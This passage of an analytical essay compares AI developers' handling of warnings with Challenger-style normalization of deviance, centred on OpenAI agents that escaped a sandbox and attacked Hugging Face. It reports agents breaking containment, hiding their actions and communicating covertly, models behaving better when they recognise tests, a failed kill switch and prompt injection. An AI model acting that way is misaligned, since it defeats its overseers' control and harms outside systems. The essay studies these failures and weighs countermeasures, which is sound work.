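| The late-May team's messages | Staff describe the message board as familiar or harmless | Staff raise a concern that nobody takes up |
| On-call notes from June 27 | Staff cite earlier tests that continued after similar behavior | Staff treat the behavior as new and misjudge it |
| Rules for stopping a test | Managers had relaxed or repeatedly waived them | The rules were missing or unclear |
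| Earlier alerts of the same kind | Staff nearly always let tests continue, with less discussion each time | Decisions varied with who was on duty |
| Approval to resume on July 7 | Managers knew that agents were communicating and accepted it | Managers did not know |

OpenAI says the leaders did not know, which would make poor triage the more likely explanation for the approval to resume. The public has almost no information about the other records. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's report included none of the employees' reasoning, and collecting it was not part of the outside investigators' task.

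The records may still emerge. In August, 15 state attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California has since complained that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that the state's lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has. If other laboratories had similar failures, an unusual culture at OpenAI would be a less likely explanation, but that would not show that OpenAI handled its own warnings well.

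On present evidence, poor triage explains more of what happened between May and July than normalization does, though normalization remains possible for June 27. If on-call staff wrote even a single note that day saying that agents always did this sort of thing, the case would look much more like the Challenger O-rings.

### When adverse evidence stopped the work

After the attack, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and on July 25 it halted all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

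OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof to those who want work to continue. On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, people who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have helped Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues on the night before Challenger's last launch, when they were asked to prove that launching was unsafe.

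The new arrangements did poorly in an early test, if California's account is right. On September 20 an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. Detection had improved since July, when OpenAI missed an attack that lasted more than two days, but stopping the run still depended on a person. OpenAI then paused training and most other work with its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

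At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits during internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

The shelved release is better evidence against normalization than the pauses in July and August. Organizations usually stop after a disaster, as NASA did after losing Challenger, so a pause at that point is little evidence of how they treat warnings that have not yet led to harm. OpenAI apparently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer had used it. But public attention was intense and investigations were under way, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would do the same under less scrutiny.

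In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face incident "a complete mistake" and said the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the new attention to safety a big cultural change. Altman also defended releasing AI systems step by step, because some risks appear only in real use. He is probably right that no laboratory test will reveal everything, but a company that relies on experience to find its mistakes has to act on what its staff observe. In May and June, some OpenAI staff had observed agents escaping from a laboratory test.

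## How far the comparison with AI developers holds, and what could counter the pattern

For Barkett and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack is one sign of a wider drift. They argued in September 2026 that the companies building the most advanced AI work under the same conditions as the organizations behind Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. On this view, a company could complete every safety process it has and still be heading for disaster. They describe four mechanisms:

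- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution end up having to prove their case.
- *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy*, Vaughan's term, keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* sets in as regulators grow closer to the companies they regulate.

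The evidence for these mechanisms in AI is uneven. Production pressure is the easiest to document. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. On August 28, two days after publishing its report on the attack, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. Outside oversight is also weak, since developers write, carry out and enforce most of the policies meant to restrain them.

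The other two mechanisms are harder to establish. Barkett and colleagues argue that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, but they do not identify a release decision in which this was decisive. For structural secrecy, they rely mainly on safety researchers who left in public protest. Those researchers may be right about their employers, but they are a small and self-selected group. Even strong evidence for all four mechanisms would show only that conditions favor drift, because a company can work under pressure, with a weak regulator, and never loosen a standard.

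### Drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues concede that the same facts also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. A company that rewrites its safety policy may be abandoning a promise or correcting a rule that didn't work. They propose to tell the two apart by collecting successive versions of safety policies and comparing the changes with events at the time. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, and limits on dangerous capabilities should become stricter or more precise. If companies are normalizing deviance, changes should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust its rules to the competition should become entrenched.

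This is a good test because the documents are public and its results could contradict the theory. But timing alone is weak evidence. If rivals release 20 major models a year at random intervals, about 80% of all days fall within a month after a release, so most policy changes will too, whatever their cause. Whether a change loosens or tightens a rule is better evidence, although a company may also loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was too strict. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the company gave a safety reason for the change and whether that reason holds up.

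The security researcher Johann Rehberger made the narrower claim in December 2025 that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and let it trigger consequential actions, although the models do not consistently follow instructions (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). The danger is greatest when an attacker hides commands in a web page or e-mail that the model reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time companies relax or drop human review because "it worked last time."

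Prompt injection makes a clean record even less informative than it was for the shuttle, because the record depends on what attackers have tried. An e-mail assistant that obeys hidden commands 5% of the time could process millions of ordinary messages without an incident. But if someone sends it 100 messages with hidden commands, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Rehberger describes a trend without measuring it. Researchers could measure it by listing products that once required human approval before acting, finding out which no longer do, and checking what evidence the companies gave for the change.

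### Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi. As far as Robinson knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

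He mainly criticized *iterative deployment*, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an NPR interview transcript, he said that this had worked well for chatbots, but he thought agents that act in the world need far more rigor and redundancy. In his example, a tired airport mechanic checks the wrong box, but other safeguards keep the error from causing a crash.

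NASA loosened its limit on O-ring erosion while the joint stayed much the same, whereas Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI's care has not kept pace with its increasingly dangerous systems. The safety margin shrinks in both cases, but a researcher who searched OpenAI's policies for relaxed rules could miss the problem Robinson describes.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that Robinson was not a programmer or data scientist. His team explained the models and their risks to outsiders, so he is a better witness to how OpenAI prepared its launches than to whether a particular safeguard would work. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and had done both in the preceding months. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct".

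Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, because this speeds up releases without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment.

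These positions are compatible, and Brundage's distinction suggests a check. Before a release, a company could list the flaws it knows about and the questions it can answer only through real use. If later reports mostly concern the listed flaws, the company has learned little from the release.

### Neglected security or normalized deviance?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan regard the 2026 incidents as primarily a security failure. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that known methods of *AI control*, which restrict and monitor agents, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They expect further spending on control to achieve more than further spending on *alignment*, the effort to make models act as people intend. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

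If OpenAI neglected basic precautions, normalization may be the wrong explanation, because people cannot drift from a standard they never adopted. Barkett and colleagues answer that in a young industry, practices that would look deviant beside a mature standard become the standard. That may be true, but it stretches Vaughan's concept to cover almost any bad practice. In her account, people come to set aside a requirement they originally had. OpenAI did have a requirement of this kind, since it had designed the sandbox to isolate the agents, so it is fair to ask whether staff had stopped taking breaches seriously.

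Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. Their security explanation does not show why a company with OpenAI's money and expertise did not use existing methods. Their call for standards of organizational governance suggests that they too see part of the answer in how companies make decisions.

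They are more hopeful than Barkett and colleagues about warnings. They think the incidents support the hypothesis that AI risks grow gradually, because the agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But NASA and Thiokol had nearly nine years of warnings about the booster joint, so early evidence helps only if someone acts on it.

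### Where AI differs from aerospace

AI developers see too many anomalies to treat each one as a serious warning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* says OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 1% of harmless ones, and 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million runs, it will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 90 are real. Staff who assume each alarm is false will be right more than 99% of the time.

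AI developers also have far more data than NASA did. NASA could hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000 after 24 shuttle flights, but a developer can measure the rates of many kinds of misbehavior in a day. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. Reviewers can set a limit for such a rate without investigating every attempt. They would be normalizing the behavior if the next model tried to escape in 2% of runs and they accepted that because it was close to 1.5%.

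Engineers can measure how deeply an O-ring has eroded, but developers have no comparable way to measure whether a model is becoming less trustworthy. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether an AI system's behavior is an anomaly, and they think this makes the danger worse. It does make flattery or deception harder to judge than erosion. But precise measurements did not prevent the Challenger disaster, and people trusted an unsound limit partly because of them. Some AI requirements are also perfectly clear, such as keeping an agent off the internet, and OpenAI's staff could see in May that one agent had reached it. For now, developers can also read much of what agents write as they reason, but many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would take that evidence away.

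Because developers replace their models so often, a precedent should lose force with each release. The shuttle flew with much the same joint for years, so each flight seemed to be evidence about the next. A new model may lack its predecessor's faults or have worse ones. Suppose a developer has seen a million clean sessions with the old model, enough to put its failure rate below about 3 in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the new model differs in an important way, and such a model would fail once in 1,000 sessions, the expected failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible difference, and another million sessions with the old model would not reduce it. Barkett and colleagues therefore want separate safety evidence for each generation. But managers can still carry over a habit of accepting certain alerts, since the people and rules stay the same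 when the model changes.

Software is also much easier to withdraw than a spacecraft or an airliner. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes less drastic options, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people use a model, removing features or forbidding particular uses. Because stopping is easier, developers are less tempted to explain a problem away.

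But O'Brien and colleagues also list reasons why a company might hesitate to withdraw a model. Customers come to depend on it, a withdrawal can damage the company's reputation, and a competitor may not follow. The company also can't recall a model whose files others have downloaded. A withdrawal can also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so in under three days, before OpenAI knew they had escaped. Robinson cited a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If managers approve a doubtful release because they can always reverse it, the ease of withdrawal may even encourage them to discount anomalies.

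Unlike hardware, an AI model may recognize a test and behave better during it. NASA's ground tests of the Orion heat shield also gave misleadingly good results, but only because the heating was wrong. OpenAI's researchers found that one model correctly identified at least 98.9% of the material from traditional tests. If a model always behaved well when it recognized a test, only about 110 of 10,000 such tests would be informative. With no failures in 10,000 informative tests, a developer could put the failure rate below about 1 in 3,300, but with 110 it could claim only that the rate was below about 1 in 37. Field evidence therefore matters more for AI than for the shuttle, and discounting it is a more serious mistake.

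Finally, AI developers already know about the danger. Barkett and colleagues grant that the field is much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, and that some companies have made safety commentary part of their commercial identity. It is hard to imagine someone at Thiokol in 1985 publicly agreeing with a departing critic, as Achiam did. But NASA knew the Challenger findings in detail and still lost Columbia. People can also use another organization's failure to reassure themselves. Based on his own conversations, Mowshowitz reports that many people at Anthropic expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. This is one observer's impression, but it illustrates how people can know about normalization of deviance without applying the concept to themselves.

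### Countermeasures

The main proposals interrupt different steps of Vaughan's five-step cycle.

| Countermeasure | Step it interrupts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping criteria fixed in advance | Accepting the risk | Reviewers cannot choose the limit after seeing the result |
| Written answers to dissent | Reviewing the evidence | Someone has to answer an objection before the decision |
| A safety function outside the release chain | Accepting the risk | People responsible for the schedule cannot approve the release alone |
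| Embedded outside evaluators | Acknowledging and reviewing | Outsiders see the evidence before managers summarize it |
| Independent root-cause investigation | Returning to operation | Work waits until someone has explained the anomaly |
| Incident-reporting duties | Acknowledging the danger | Regulators learn of it too |

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from other industries, and much of it consists of accidents that a measure might have prevented. Such evidence is weak because it leaves out cases where the same measure failed or was unnecessary.

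The O-ring history shows why stopping criteria are needed, but also their main weakness, which is that they can be waived. Thiokol set its erosion limit after finding erosion, and a limit fixed earlier would have been harder to adjust. Lawrence Mulloy's launch constraint was in force before the flights it covered, but he waived it every time. Barkett and colleagues want developers to proceed to each stage of a release only with positive evidence of safety, and to separate the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it. Mulloy held both kinds of authority over the constraint, so separating them would address his case directly.

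False alarms are the main drawback. If a company runs 20 independent checks, each of which wrongly fails 5% of harmless models, it will stop 64% of its harmless releases. Managers will then have good reason to loosen the checks, which can start a gradual acceptance of danger. A company can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which repeat test would overturn a failed check, so that nobody invents one under pressure.

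Barkett and colleagues would also require a company to record safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. A duty to answer would have helped John Miller, whose memos about the booster joint apparently got no reply. It would have done less for Rodney Rocha, who never sent his strongest e-mail about Columbia and also needed a safe way to object. But NASA's waivers were in writing too, and without further requirements staff will soon give every objection a standard reply. A written answer improves the decision only if it meets the standards for a genuine answer, such as making a prediction that someone then checks.

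The evidence for an independent safety function is mixed. When NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the case for flying after the STS-112 foam strike, the meeting changed the label on the problem but not the decision to fly. His independence let him ask the question, but to change the outcome he would have had to withhold approval until someone tested the foam. However, safety staff with that authority may block reasonably safe releases if they are held responsible for accidents but not for delays.

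Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see anomalies early without depending on the company for their careers. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI only after the attack. An evaluator already working there in May could have asked about the agents' message board when staff noticed it.

Boeing's history shows why access alone is not enough. In 2016, an employee asked the right question about a false MCAS sensor reading but got a wrong answer. An outside evaluator would need the power to test such an answer. Barkett and colleagues add that evaluators should be free to publish and should not be funded by the companies they assess. Long cooperation with those companies could still make evaluators less critical.

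METR proposed independent root-cause investigations after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and check whether the planned fix addresses it.

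To do this, the researchers would need to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They could get stronger evidence from *ablation tests*, in which they remove part of the training data and see whether the behavior changes. Such tests are far more useful than a plausible story because they can prove an explanation wrong.

The Artemis heat shield investigation is some evidence for this approach, because an independent team checked NASA's explanation and the results of the next flight supported it. But that work took years, and METR expects a full AI investigation to take weeks or months. If only 1% of 10,000 incidents each needed a two-month investigation, they would take one team 200 months. Companies therefore have to choose which incidents to investigate fully, and they may pass over a dangerous anomaly that looks minor.

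### Incident-reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

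- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

The requirement of harm leaves out many near misses. Under a similar rule, NASA would not have had to report O-ring damage in the shuttle's boosters until Challenger broke apart. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the law after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the narrower coverage a mistake. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI also wanted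 the state to expand the law's safeguards.

Every three months, large developers must also send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could reveal problems before a release, but they can leave out the evidence that matters, as the O-ring charts did by the time they reached NASA headquarters. The penalties are also small. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of revenue.

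New York's RAISE Act, another state law for frontier developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, its category for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the way California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If they are right, California's treatment of near misses could matter well beyond the state.

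In the airline records, airlines improved after one another's accidents, which gives some reason to expect that shared reports would help. But they did not improve after ambiguous near misses, so a report would probably do more good if it explained how the incident could have ended. Voluntary cooperation has already produced shared reports. In May 2026, METR published 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to hide what they had done. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all contributed models and non-public information.

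Barkett and colleagues favor a system like aviation's anonymous, no-fault reporting scheme, which encourages people to report their own mistakes. But easy reporting can become routine, as it did with foam damage at NASA. If an office with ten analysts received 10,000 reports a year, each analyst would have to process four every working day, leaving little time to question a company's explanation. A reporting form could guard against this with questions about which safety claim the incident contradicts and what the company has done since to test that claim.
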